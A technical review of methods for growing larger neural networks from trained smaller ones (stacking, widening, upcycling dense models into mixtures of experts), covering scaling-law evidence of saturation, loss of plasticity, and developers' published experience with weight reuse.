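A developer who grows a network on a schedule decides when the small stage ends, but one who starts from a finished model has to accept the training it has already had, which is usually far more than anyone would have chosen before growing it. Du and colleagues grew their 7-billion-parameter model from one a quarter of its size that had trained on 10 billion tokens, about 6 per parameter. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, tried to enlarge a small model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 1,500 per parameter.

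The learning rate has also fallen almost to zero by the end of a model's training, so the developer has to raise it again, and the loss often rises before it falls. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) instead kept the low final rate with a 100-million-parameter base model, and the larger model ended with a higher loss.

The compute for training the base model has already been used, so reusing its weights can be worthwhile even when the larger model keeps only a small part of what the base model learned.

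### More training before, smaller gains after

Liew and Kato ran more than 450 experiments to measure how a base model's training affects the larger model. They trained base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on D1 tokens, enlarged them, and trained the results on another D2 tokens of the same kind of text. Their main method was to double the depth by stacking. The final loss followed

L = A × D1^(−a1) × D2^(−a2 + a3 log D1) + E,

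where log is the natural logarithm and A, a1, a2, a3 and E are positive constants.

D1 appears twice, with opposite effects. The factor A × D1^(−a1) shrinks as the base model trains for longer, so the larger model starts from a lower loss. But the loss then falls as D2^(−(a2 − a3 log D1)), and this exponent gets closer to zero as D1 rises, so each further token reduces the loss less. Liew and Kato call this saturation.

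To cover models of different sizes, they add a size term, B/N^b, where N is the size of the base model. For stacking, they report A = 33.394, a1 = 0.087, a2 = 0.119, a3 = 0.003, B = 22.471, b = 0.173 and E = 0.041. With a base model of 522 million parameters, the size term and E add up to 0.738, regardless of the number of tokens.

If this base model trains on 10 billion tokens, the factor A × D1^(−a1) is 4.50, and the exponent of D2 is 0.119 − 0.003 × 23.03, or 0.050. If it trains on 100 billion tokens, the factor falls to 3.69 and the exponent to 0.043. The table gives the loss of the doubled model in each case.

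| Tokens after growth | Base trained on 10 billion | Base trained on 100 billion | Advantage of the longer-trained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.339 | 2.250 | 0.089 |
| 10 billion | 2.166 | 2.108 | 0.058 |
| 100 billion | 2.010 | 1.979 | 0.032 |
| 1 trillion | 1.872 | 1.862 | 0.011 |
| 10 trillion | 1.749 | 1.756 | −0.007 |

The benefit of ten times as much base training shrinks as D2 grows, and the extra training does harm once D2 passes about 3.9 trillion tokens. At that point log D2 equals a1/a3, which is 29 with these constants.

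That turning point is very uncertain because Liew and Kato give a3 to only one significant figure. Any value from 0.0025 to 0.0035 rounds to 0.003, and over that range the turning point could be anywhere between 62 billion tokens and more than 1,000 trillion. The rounding also shifts the losses, and for the pair in the example, the printed constants give losses about 0.2 lower than Liew and Kato measured. Setting a3 to roughly 0.0033 matches their measurements closely and moves the turning point to a few hundred billion tokens.

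The measured losses are a safer guide. They are for the same base model, doubled to about 1 billion parameters, and have an estimated error of 0.0012 to 0.0016.

| Tokens after growth | Base trained on 9 billion | Base trained on 74 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
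| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The gap halves over this range, as the law implies, but the longer-trained base is still ahead at the end. Liew and Kato looked for a reversal in a much smaller pair, trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter of the base model. By then the differences were smaller than the noise. The evidence therefore indicates that the benefit of more base training wears off, but not that more base training makes the larger model worse.

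Saturation still matters for how to divide compute between the two stages. The 74-billion-token base model trained on 65 billion more tokens than the other base model. At half the final size, that extra training took as much compute as 32 billion tokens at full size, and it lowered the larger model's loss by 0.008 after 148 billion tokens. Training the larger model grown from the less-trained base on another 37 billion tokens lowered its loss by 0.017, nearly twice as much per unit of compute. A developer who has to train both models should therefore keep the first stage short.

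Several checks support the form of the law. For stacking, the typical error in predicting a run left out of the fit was 0.0028 when the law included the interaction between D1 and D2, and 0.0078 when it did not. The same form also fitted best when Liew and Kato widened the network by copying neurons, when they kept its size and trained it further on code or mathematics, and when they took the base model from before the final decay, while the learning rate was still constant. The decayed learning rate of a finished model therefore does not fully explain the saturation, and a network grown on schedule could saturate too if its small stage lasted long enough.

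### When to train from scratch

Liew and Kato's rule is to fit one law to grown models and another to models trained from scratch at the larger size. The developer enters the base model's D1 and the number of tokens available for the larger model into both laws, and chooses the option with the lower predicted loss. Growing a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters worked better than training from scratch when few tokens were available for the larger model, but worse when many were.

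Liew and Kato also calculate a threshold, D*. If the base model and the larger model each train on D* tokens, the larger model ends with the same loss as one trained from scratch on D* tokens, so the base model's training has contributed nothing. They put D* at 13 trillion tokens for a base model of 100 billion parameters, and their formula gives about 100 trillion for one of 0.5 billion.

These figures have the same rounding problem. The printed constants reproduce them, but with a3 near 0.0033, the value that matches the measured losses, the threshold for the 0.5-billion-parameter base falls to tens of billions of tokens. That lower threshold fits better with a plot of measured losses in which training from scratch overtakes growth. Developers would do better to use this method with constants fitted to their own runs.

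The rule also leaves out the compute used to train the base model. At D*, a developer who had trained the base model for this purpose would have used 50% more compute in total than training from scratch, with no gain. When the base model's compute is included, the break-even point comes much earlier.

### How much larger the new model can be

Liew and Kato mostly doubled the model's size. Mallik and colleagues also varied the growth factor, using shrink-zero-perturb and, for comparison, Net2Net. Their language models all had 8 layers and differed only in width, ranging from 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

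For each final size, they grew models from smaller models of several sizes and compared them with a model trained from scratch. At each level of compute, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the growth factor. As the growth factor rises above 1, the loss first falls and then rises. The largest growth factor that still helps is the one at which the loss returns to the from-scratch level.

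The table gives this limit for a model of 287 million parameters grown by shrink-zero-perturb and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A limit of 1 means no growth factor helped.

| Share of the full run's compute | Limit, base model free | Limit, base model's compute included |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 64% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 76% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 88% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 1.0 |

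Early in the run, even a model grown to twelve times the size of its base was ahead of one trained from scratch. By the end, growth helped only up to a factor of about 4.6. The earlier paper *Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models* (2024) reported that reusing weights sped up training even when they came from a much smaller model. Both results can be right, because a large growth factor can speed up early training without improving the final loss.

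The last column includes the base model's compute, so it is the relevant comparison for a developer who has no model yet. On this measure, growth was ahead for the first three-quarters of the run but then lost its lead, and by the end training from scratch was the best use of the compute. The last two rows fall in the final fifth of training, when the learning rate was decreasing. The model trained from scratch apparently gained more from that decrease, so a comparison stopped earlier would have favoured growth.

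Net2Net did worse. For models of 135 million and 287 million parameters, its limit had fallen to 1 by the end of the run, even without counting the base model's training.

The limits are rough estimates. When Mallik and colleagues refitted the parabola to resampled data for the 287-million-parameter model, the final limit averaged 4.2 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The best growth factor was between 2.0 and 2.3 in full-length runs, but they tested too few small factors to locate it precisely. They recommend doubling as the most reliable choice for a developer who can do only one run.

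One likely reason for the limit is that the old weights fill only a fraction 1/g of a widened weight matrix, which is half of it at a growth factor g of 2 and an eighth at 8. Mallik and colleagues found that the more a model was grown, the more its weights behaved like those of a model trained from scratch. They also suggest that the old weights can keep a much larger model stuck in a poor region of weight space, so that it does worse than it would have from random weights.

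### How long the advantage lasts

The advantage of reuse also shrinks as the larger model trains for longer. Mallik and colleagues trained on 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter and fitted one scaling law to models trained from scratch and another to models that had roughly doubled in size, both in the form Hoffmann and colleagues used. For a final size of 77 million parameters, these laws predict that the grown model's loss is lower than that of the model trained from scratch by about 0.02 at 10 tokens per parameter and 0.01 at 20, with no advantage by about 40. At 287 million parameters, the predicted advantage falls from 0.04 at 10 tokens per parameter to 0.03 at 30.

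They conclude that reuse is most likely to help at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, roughly the amount that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Reuse helps least with small models for everyday use, which often train on many times that amount because longer training lowers their loss while they remain cheap to run.

The fitted laws shouldn't be extended much further. E should depend only on the text, but its fitted value is 1.28 for grown models and 1.40 for those trained from scratch. This difference cannot be a real property of the text, yet it alone makes the laws favour growth at very large sizes, however long training lasts.

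The limit of 20 tokens per parameter may also apply only to width. Du and colleagues still gained a lot from stacking layers after more than 40 tokens per parameter, though from a base model that had barely trained. Mallik and colleagues also grew a 1.2-billion-parameter model that beat the one trained from scratch on all six downstream tests, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, but they compared only one model of each kind.

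### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling adds capacity without widening or deepening the network. The developer copies each chosen feed-forward block of a trained dense model into several identical experts, keeps all the other weights, and adds a router with random weights. The experts start out identical, so the router's choice among them makes little difference at first. They specialize as they process different tokens.

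#### The original claim

*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced this idea. They converted half of the feed-forward blocks in their trained models, usually into 32 experts each, and compared this "upcycling" with continuing to train the dense model. For one image classifier, gaining one point of accuracy on a test with ten training images per class took 13% more training time with upcycling and 58% more with continued dense training. Upcycled language models gained 1.5 to 2 points on a set of language-understanding tests after about 50% more training.

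On language, a mixture of experts trained from scratch needed about 120% of the compute used to train the original dense model to catch up with the upcycled model. Someone who already had a dense model, and had less compute available than its original training used, would therefore do better to upcycle it.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues tested whether the amount of dense training mattered by upcycling an image classifier into a mixture of experts at several points in its training. The gain over continuing to train the dense model was fairly consistent. This may not contradict the saturation law, because continued training of the dense model also has diminishing returns. The experiment doesn't show how a mixture of experts trained from scratch would have compared at each point.

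#### The OLMoE test

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the comparison while designing OLMoE, an openly published mixture of experts. They upcycled OLMo-1B, their dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a network with 8 experts per layer, two of them active for each token. They then trained it on another 610 billion tokens, alongside a network of the same design that started from random weights.

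The from-scratch network caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead from about 600 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this as 25% of the dense model's budget, compared with the 120% that Komatsuzaki and colleagues reported in 2022. But the 25% is a ratio of tokens. In models with similar proportions, running two experts takes about 1.75 times as much compute per token as running the dense model, so the share of compute was probably closer to 45%. Upcycling still lost its advantage far sooner than in the 2022 study.

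Muennighoff and colleagues offer several reasons. The earlier study used a different kind of language model and a different routing method, in which experts choose tokens rather than tokens choosing experts. OLMo-1B had also trained for so long that its weights were probably near the best possible for a dense model, which left little room to explore different weights after copying. Adding noise to the copied weights did not help.

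Upcycling also tied the new network to old design choices. OLMo-1B lacked a normalization step that made training more stable, and its initial random weights came from a distribution that later proved less stable. The developers could have added the normalization step to the upcycled network, but they could not have changed the dense model's initial weights. In the comparison, the from-scratch network used these same settings and still outperformed the upcycled one.

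#### A scaling law for upcycling

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, proposed a scaling law that could reconcile these results. It has the same form as the law for stacking, with D1 as the number of tokens used to train the dense model and D2 as the number used after upcycling. Their upcycled models also started at a lower loss but improved more slowly when the dense model had been trained for longer. They suggest that copies of an expert diverge less easily when its weights are already close to their best values.

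The length of the dense model's training could therefore explain part of the disagreement, since upcycling keeps its advantage for longer when the dense model has trained for less time. Network size also matters. Liew, Kato and Takase calculated the same kind of threshold as Liew and Kato, this time for networks with 8 experts, two of them active. The threshold was only 4 billion tokens for a dense model of 1 billion parameters, and lower still for larger models. Finished models have usually trained on far more tokens than that, so a developer with enough compute for a long run would normally do better training from scratch.

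The law can't predict the result of the OLMoE test in detail. Liew, Kato and Takase trained on at most a few hundred billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for OLMo-1B, and small changes in the law's constants can reverse the predicted order of two models whose losses differ by a few hundredths.

They also asked what to do with a fixed amount of compute and no existing model. Under their fitted laws, training a network of the best size from scratch, whether dense or mixture of experts, beat training a dense model and then upcycling it. This agrees with Mallik and colleagues' result when they counted the base model's compute. Neither result rules out a benefit from growing a barely trained network, because both base models had already trained for a substantial time.

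### Loss of plasticity

Both saturation and the poor results of long-trained base models resemble loss of plasticity, in which a trained network becomes worse at learning from new data. A network can lose plasticity without forgetting what it has learned, so it may still perform its old task perfectly but learn a new one slowly or badly.

#### Warm-started image classifiers

Networks of fixed size can also have this problem. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019, published at NeurIPS 2020), Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until the classifiers stopped improving, then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with others of the same size trained on all the data from random weights.

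| Images | Optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer network on images it had not trained on. The warm-started networks fitted the training images as well as the others did, but generalized worse. Warm-starting reduced accuracy only slightly on the easy house-number images, and hardly at all for logistic regression, a simple model whose training always leads to the same best solution.

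A few epochs of training on the first half of the data were enough to make the final network worse. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, and some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but only by training for about as long. The final weights of those networks had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that they had lost what they learned in the first round. Penalties on large weights and two other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

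#### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams's remedy is to shrink the weights by a factor λ and add noise before the second round of training, a method Mallik and colleagues later extended to larger networks. With moderate shrinking, the network keeps most of what it has learned. In a simple ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking the weights multiplies all the output scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same and the network only becomes less confident.

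A classifier with two classes shows why lower confidence helps. Suppose the network scores the class it favours 4 higher than the other, which gives that class a probability of 98.2%. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is 0.018 in size if the network is right and 0.982 if it is wrong. A new image that the network gets wrong therefore has about 55 times as much influence on training as an image it already classifies correctly.

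Multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.4 reduces the difference in scores to 1.6 and the probability to 83.2%. The two gradients become 0.168 and 0.832, a ratio of about 5. New images still have more influence but no longer dominate. Ash and Adams measured this effect in a real network and found that, after a plain warm start, the gradients from new images were much larger than those from old ones. Shrinking and perturbing the weights brought the two closer in size.

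The more the weights shrink, the longer the network takes to train. Setting λ close to 0 amounts to starting from random weights, while setting it to 1 with no noise gives a plain warm start. Ash and Adams found that with some values in between, the network generalized about as well as one started from random weights and trained faster.

When Mallik and colleagues enlarged language models, they tested a range of values for λ, the factor that multiplies the old weights. The best values were usually 0.2 to 0.4, which shrink those weights to less than half their original size. Shrinking also let the weights move further from their starting point and made the attention layers use more independent directions.

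Ash and Adams trained repeatedly on a few tens of thousands of images until their classifiers fitted the images perfectly, but a language model usually trains on each document once or a few times. Its weights may therefore need less repair, or a different kind.

#### Language models that keep learning

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the weights that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a ninth language. They measured how quickly its loss fell, then discarded the copy.

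Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had earlier in training. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters slowed down after the first cycle, while one with 83 million slowed down only after the seventh. Before slowing down, the larger models had become better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because the other languages helped. The researchers reset the optimiser for each language, so leftover optimiser state can't explain the slowdown. It also occurred when they mixed the languages throughout training, so it doesn't require sudden changes in the data.

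The problem appeared later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Increasing model size alone therefore seems unlikely to prevent it in a model that keeps training.

It is less clear that plasticity loss is what limits growth. Seven cycles are 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter for the 83-million-parameter model. Liew and Kato's 522-million-parameter base model had trained on at most about 140 tokens per parameter when its advantage was already wearing off, so the two effects may have different causes. But the Vietnamese test could miss the early stages of plasticity loss, since the benefit of knowing other languages would hide a small decline. The number of tokens before onset also grows more slowly than model size, so a model with billions of parameters should lose plasticity at fewer tokens per parameter than the small ones did.

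### Causes and remedies still missing

Researchers have not found a measurement that reliably predicts which base models will grow badly. Liew and Kato found larger gradients after growth when the base model had trained for longer, which could mean that its weights lay in a region where small changes have large effects. But they found no clear trend in the size of the weights or the variability of the loss during training, and only a rough trend in a direct measure of how sharply the loss curves. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that as plasticity declined, weights became larger, more neurons were inactive, and more attention heads were no longer useful. They do not claim that any of these changes causes the decline.

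The obvious remedies have had mixed results. Liew and Kato's models already used gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, and layer normalization, but still saturated. Adding noise without shrinking did not fix Muennighoff and colleagues' upcycled model. Shrink-zero-perturb did help Mallik and colleagues, but they did not vary how long the base model trained, so they can't tell whether shrinking slows saturation or just gives every grown model a better start.

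An experiment could separate these possibilities by repeating Liew and Kato's grid of base-model tokens and later tokens, once with plain stacking or copying and once after shrinking the old weights and adding noise. If shrinking restores plasticity, a3 should fall towards zero, and extra training of the base model should keep helping however long the larger model trains. The grid would also need to cover several growth factors, because neither scaling law has a variable for how much the model grows.

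## What developers have done when they needed a larger model

Developers can rarely run a full comparison on the models they release, because training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters twice would double the cost. Most test reuse on a smaller model for a small part of the planned run, then commit to one choice.

### Growing early in a very long run

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, grew LongCat-Flash during training. The model is a mixture of experts with 560 billion total parameters and about 27 billion active ones. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies to make 28 layers, and trained the result on more than 20 trillion tokens. The larger model continued from the same point in the learning-rate schedule, so Meituan did not have to restart the schedule, as developers do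 when they enlarge a finished model.

The small stage saved at most 0.25% of the run's compute, because it covered less than 0.5% of the tokens and used about half the compute per token. Nearly all of any gain therefore had to come from faster learning after growth, as with Du and colleagues' stacked models. In trials with 6 billion active parameters, the loss rose after stacking, then fell faster than in a model that started from random weights, and ended lower.

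The developers offer two possible reasons. Small models learn quickly, so they may provide better starting weights, and stacking may keep the weights from degenerating during training. They warn that training the small model for too long seems to make the larger one learn less from each token, which agrees with Liew and Kato's saturation law. But they don't say how long is too long, and they didn't train the 560-billion-parameter model from random weights for comparison.

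Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, also started its larger PLaMo 2 models from smaller ones. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* describes a trial in which an 8-billion-parameter model with reused weights kept a lower training loss than one started from random weights and did better on several tests. The developers wrote that such gains usually shrink or reverse as training continues. They reused weights anyway because extended training is expensive, so they expected reuse to help more often than it hurt.

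Reuse is less risky for larger models. Mallik and colleagues' limit for reuse, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes to 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and 620 billion for PLaMo 2's 31-billion-parameter model. A developer with a fixed amount of text is therefore less likely to exceed that limit with the larger model.

### Carrying weights into a new design

A developer's newest design often differs from the previous one, so only some of the old weights fit the new model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes moving from a mixture of experts with 102 billion total parameters to one with 250 billion. The new model uses a form of attention that needs less computation in three-quarters of its layers and has 320 experts per layer instead of 128.

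Upstage kept the number of layers, the width and the vocabulary unchanged so that it could reuse weights wherever the two designs matched. It reused the token embeddings, most of the standard attention weights, some of the new attention weights, and the one expert in each layer that processes every token. These total 5.69 billion parameters, or 2.3% of the new model. Upstage started the other experts from random weights, reasoning that 128 experts could not map neatly onto 320 and that copying them to fill the gap might leave too many alike.

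Upstage tested the transfer on a 200-billion-parameter version of the design, changing only the starting weights. The model reached a training loss of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens with the transferred weights and after 21.5 billion without them. The advantage was still widening at that point. But the 8.9 billion tokens saved are less than 0.1% of the roughly 12 trillion that Upstage then used to train the full model, so the test shows a faster start and provides little evidence about the finished model.

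### Opposite choices for five trillion tokens

Two groups planning runs of about 5 trillion tokens reached opposite conclusions about upcycling. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) upcycled a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters into mixtures of experts with 8 billion and 17.3 billion total parameters. They did this to reduce the compute needed for pretraining, then trained on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages.

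Their experts are much smaller than the dense model's feed-forward blocks, so they cut each block into 8 slices for one model and 4 for the other. They copied the slices until they had 232 experts per layer in the first model and 256 in the second, so about 29 experts started from each slice in the first and 64 in the second. To help the copies specialize, they replaced part of each one with random values whose mean and variance matched those of the weights they removed.

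Jiang and colleagues compared upcycling with training from scratch for 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the full run, and the upcycled model learned much faster. OLMoE's upcycled model led for more than 100 billion tokens before the model trained from scratch overtook it, so a test of that length would have favoured upcycling there too.

*Mamoda2.5* (2026) also reused a dense model, a 5-billion-parameter one for video, because its developers considered training a large mixture of experts from scratch too expensive. It makes the experts differ in another way, by giving each one a random 1,024 of the 14,336 neurons in a dense block, so two experts share only about 7% of their neurons on average.

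At the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed OLMoE, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain why they train their mixtures of experts from scratch. Their software can convert dense models, but they give three reasons not to use it for a long run:

- If one budget has to pay for both stages, the dense model uses compute that could have trained the final design.
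- The upcycled OLMoE model lost its lead after about a tenth of a 5-trillion-token run.
- A converted model inherits the old model's design and initial weights.

If a developer already has a suitable dense model, the length of the run is a stronger argument against upcycling it than the budget. But Tao and colleagues rely on the published OLMoE test rather than a new one, and that test copied whole feed-forward blocks. They acknowledge that replacing part of each copy with random weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, can improve learning over a long run. They would still consider upcycling if a compatible dense model existed and the remaining run were short.

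They argue against converting a finished dense model. Their argument doesn't apply to a brief small-model stage like LongCat-Flash's, which used negligible compute and ended long before the small model could become overtrained.

### Gopher's trials

Gopher's developers at DeepMind tried starting larger models from smaller ones before most of this research existed. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they counted this as a success only if, after 300 billion tokens, the larger model was at least as good as one trained from scratch. They reset the optimiser's state each time they enlarged a model.

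| Base model | Larger model | Growth factor | Result against training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 million | Over 1.25 billion | Over 3 | Better at the end |
| 3 billion | 7.1 billion | 2.4 | Slightly worse at the end |
| 1.4 billion | 4.6 billion | 3.3 | Ahead for only a small part of training |

The loss jumped when the developers added parameters and then quickly returned to nearly the base model's level. This happened in every trial, so a fast recovery did not predict whether the larger model would finish ahead.

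The results also don't follow a simple rule based on growth factor or length of training. The model that gained from reuse had grown by a larger factor than the one that ended slightly worse. It had also trained on up to 240 tokens per parameter, compared with about 42 for the other model, although Mallik and colleagues found that reuse helps less as that ratio rises. The cause is unclear because there were only three trials, which also differed in how much of the growth was in depth and how much in width. The largest of these models was only a fortieth of Gopher's size.

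### OpenAI Five's surgery and fresh run

OpenAI reused weights for a different reason, to continue training a system while the game, the system's inputs and the network's design kept changing. It trained the system, OpenAI Five, to play the team video game Dota 2 from June 2018 to April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes more than twenty operations, called surgery, that fitted the trained weights to each new version.

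Most of these operations barely changed the network's size. Two months into the run, however, Berner and colleagues doubled the width of the main layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which increased the network from 43.8 million to 156.7 million parameters. In an ordinary layer, they kept the network's outputs unchanged by setting only the new neurons' outgoing weights to zero. They could not do this in the main layer because its outputs feed back into it at the next step, so the same new weights are both incoming and outgoing. If those weights had been zero, the new units would have stayed identical to one another. The researchers instead used small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably weaken the system's play.

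After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OpenAI trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights, using the final design and game version from the start. The compute figures below cover only the updates to the weights, which made up about 30% of the cost.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute | 6.7 × 10²² FLOPs | 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five |

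Rerun was still improving when its training ended, while OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill level. OpenAI Five's long training may have reduced its plasticity, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of growth, because OpenAI Five had also learned under older rules and gone through many experiments with its training settings. It had its full capacity for about eight of its ten months of training, so a shortage of early capacity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

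Surgery was still worthwhile for the project. Restarting after each of the twenty main changes would have taken about 40 months at Rerun's speed, and Rerun was that efficient only because the ten-month run had already settled the design. Berner and colleagues concluded that surgery helps while a system is changing, but that they would have little need for it if they knew the final setup in advance. By that reasoning, a language model developer with a settled design would have little need for surgery.

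### Training a family in sequence

Many developers release models in several sizes, so they already train the small ones as products. Reusing a small model's weights to start training the next size then requires no extra compute.

*Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* tested this with models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Yano and colleagues gave each model the compute needed to train it from scratch on 40 tokens per parameter, minus the compute already used on the smaller models.

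| Parameters | Tokens, separate | Compute, separate | Tokens, in sequence | Compute, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 0.24 | 40 billion | 0.24 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.96 | 60 billion | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 3.84 | 120 billion | 2.88 |
| 8 billion | 320 billion | 15.36 | 240 billion | 11.52 |
| Total | 600 billion | 20.4 | 460 billion | 15.4 |

Compute is in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. The whole family costs as much as the 8-billion-parameter model alone, a saving of 25%.

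For the largest model, this comparison uses equal total compute, counting all the smaller stages. In a version with 20 tokens per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity on held-out text of 8.61 when trained in sequence and 8.65 when trained separately, a difference in loss of about 0.005. The corresponding figures were 9.87 and 9.91 at 4 billion parameters, and 11.29 and 11.30 at 2 billion. These gains are tiny, but growth only needs to match separate training to be worthwhile for a family of models, because the smaller models then take no extra compute.

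The 8-billion-parameter model might also have benefited from text that only the smaller models had processed. To check, Yano and colleagues limited the sequence of models to 320 billion different tokens and repeated some of them in the last stage. The results hardly changed.

Lowering the learning rate as the models grew gave larger gains, but this comparison is less fair because the separate models all used the low rate that suits 8 billion parameters. Some of the grown models' advantage at the smaller sizes probably comes from a better learning rate.

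The possible saving depends on how far apart the model sizes are. If each model is g times as large as the last and trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, it takes g² times as much compute. A family of many models saves at most 1/g² of the total, which is 25% when sizes double and about 6% when they quadruple. Mallik and colleagues' limits on growth factors are another reason to keep the steps small.

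If every model instead trains on the same number of tokens, the small models account for more of the total, and the maximum saving rises to 1/g, or 50% when sizes double. But the small models then train for far longer than is best for growth. A developer could grow from an early copy of each small model and finish training the original separately, although this would lose much of the saving.

In *μpscaling small models* (2026), a widened language model based on GPT-2 matched the best loss of a model trained from scratch with 17% of that model's compute, or 45% when the total included training the base model. For an image classifier, the figures were 50% and 75%. The paper argues that the higher figures apply only when a developer trains the small model solely to enlarge it, and enlarges it only once. The GPT-2 saving is far larger than Mallik and colleagues found in full-length runs, so the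 from-scratch model may have been a weak baseline.

Preferred Networks also made one model in its family by pruning a larger one to 8 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The pruned model scored 63.5% on MMLU, compared with 57.3% for the company's earlier 8-billion-parameter model, but on a Japanese coding test the score fell from 46.3% to 37.2%. Developers who want models of several sizes can therefore also reuse a large model's training to make smaller ones.

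### What undisclosed practice leaves unknown

Developers report growing models during training more often now than in 2024, when Du and colleagues surveyed the field, but nobody knows how many others do it without saying so. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, calls growth an "open secret" that many laboratories practise without publishing their methods.

Developers can predict a large model's performance by fitting a scaling law to smaller models, then train the large one from random weights without reusing the smaller ones. So the mention of such predictions in OpenAI's GPT-4 report is weak evidence of growth, though Shravan treats it as an indirect acknowledgement.

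Shravan's unusually detailed report describes growing a dense model of 1.78 billion parameters through two intermediate sizes into a mixture of experts with nearly 119 billion, on a single machine with eight GPUs. It also lists mistakes that damaged what the model had learned even though the losses looked plausible. Shravan reports no benchmark scores and trained no matching model from scratch, so the work shows that such growth is feasible but not whether it produced a better model.

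Failed attempts are probably the largest gap in the public record. A company that tries growth on a small model and finds no benefit has little reason to publish, so the public cases may overstate how often growth works. Gopher's trials are a rare exception, and Berner and colleagues mention many unsuccessful surgeries without describing most of them.

Published figures for training compute are also unreliable when a developer never mentions the base model it started from, because outsiders can't count the compute used to train that model. Berner and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own figures, since a count that begins at the last restart leaves out all the training before it. Comparing the training compute of two finished models may therefore mean comparing a complete run with part of one.
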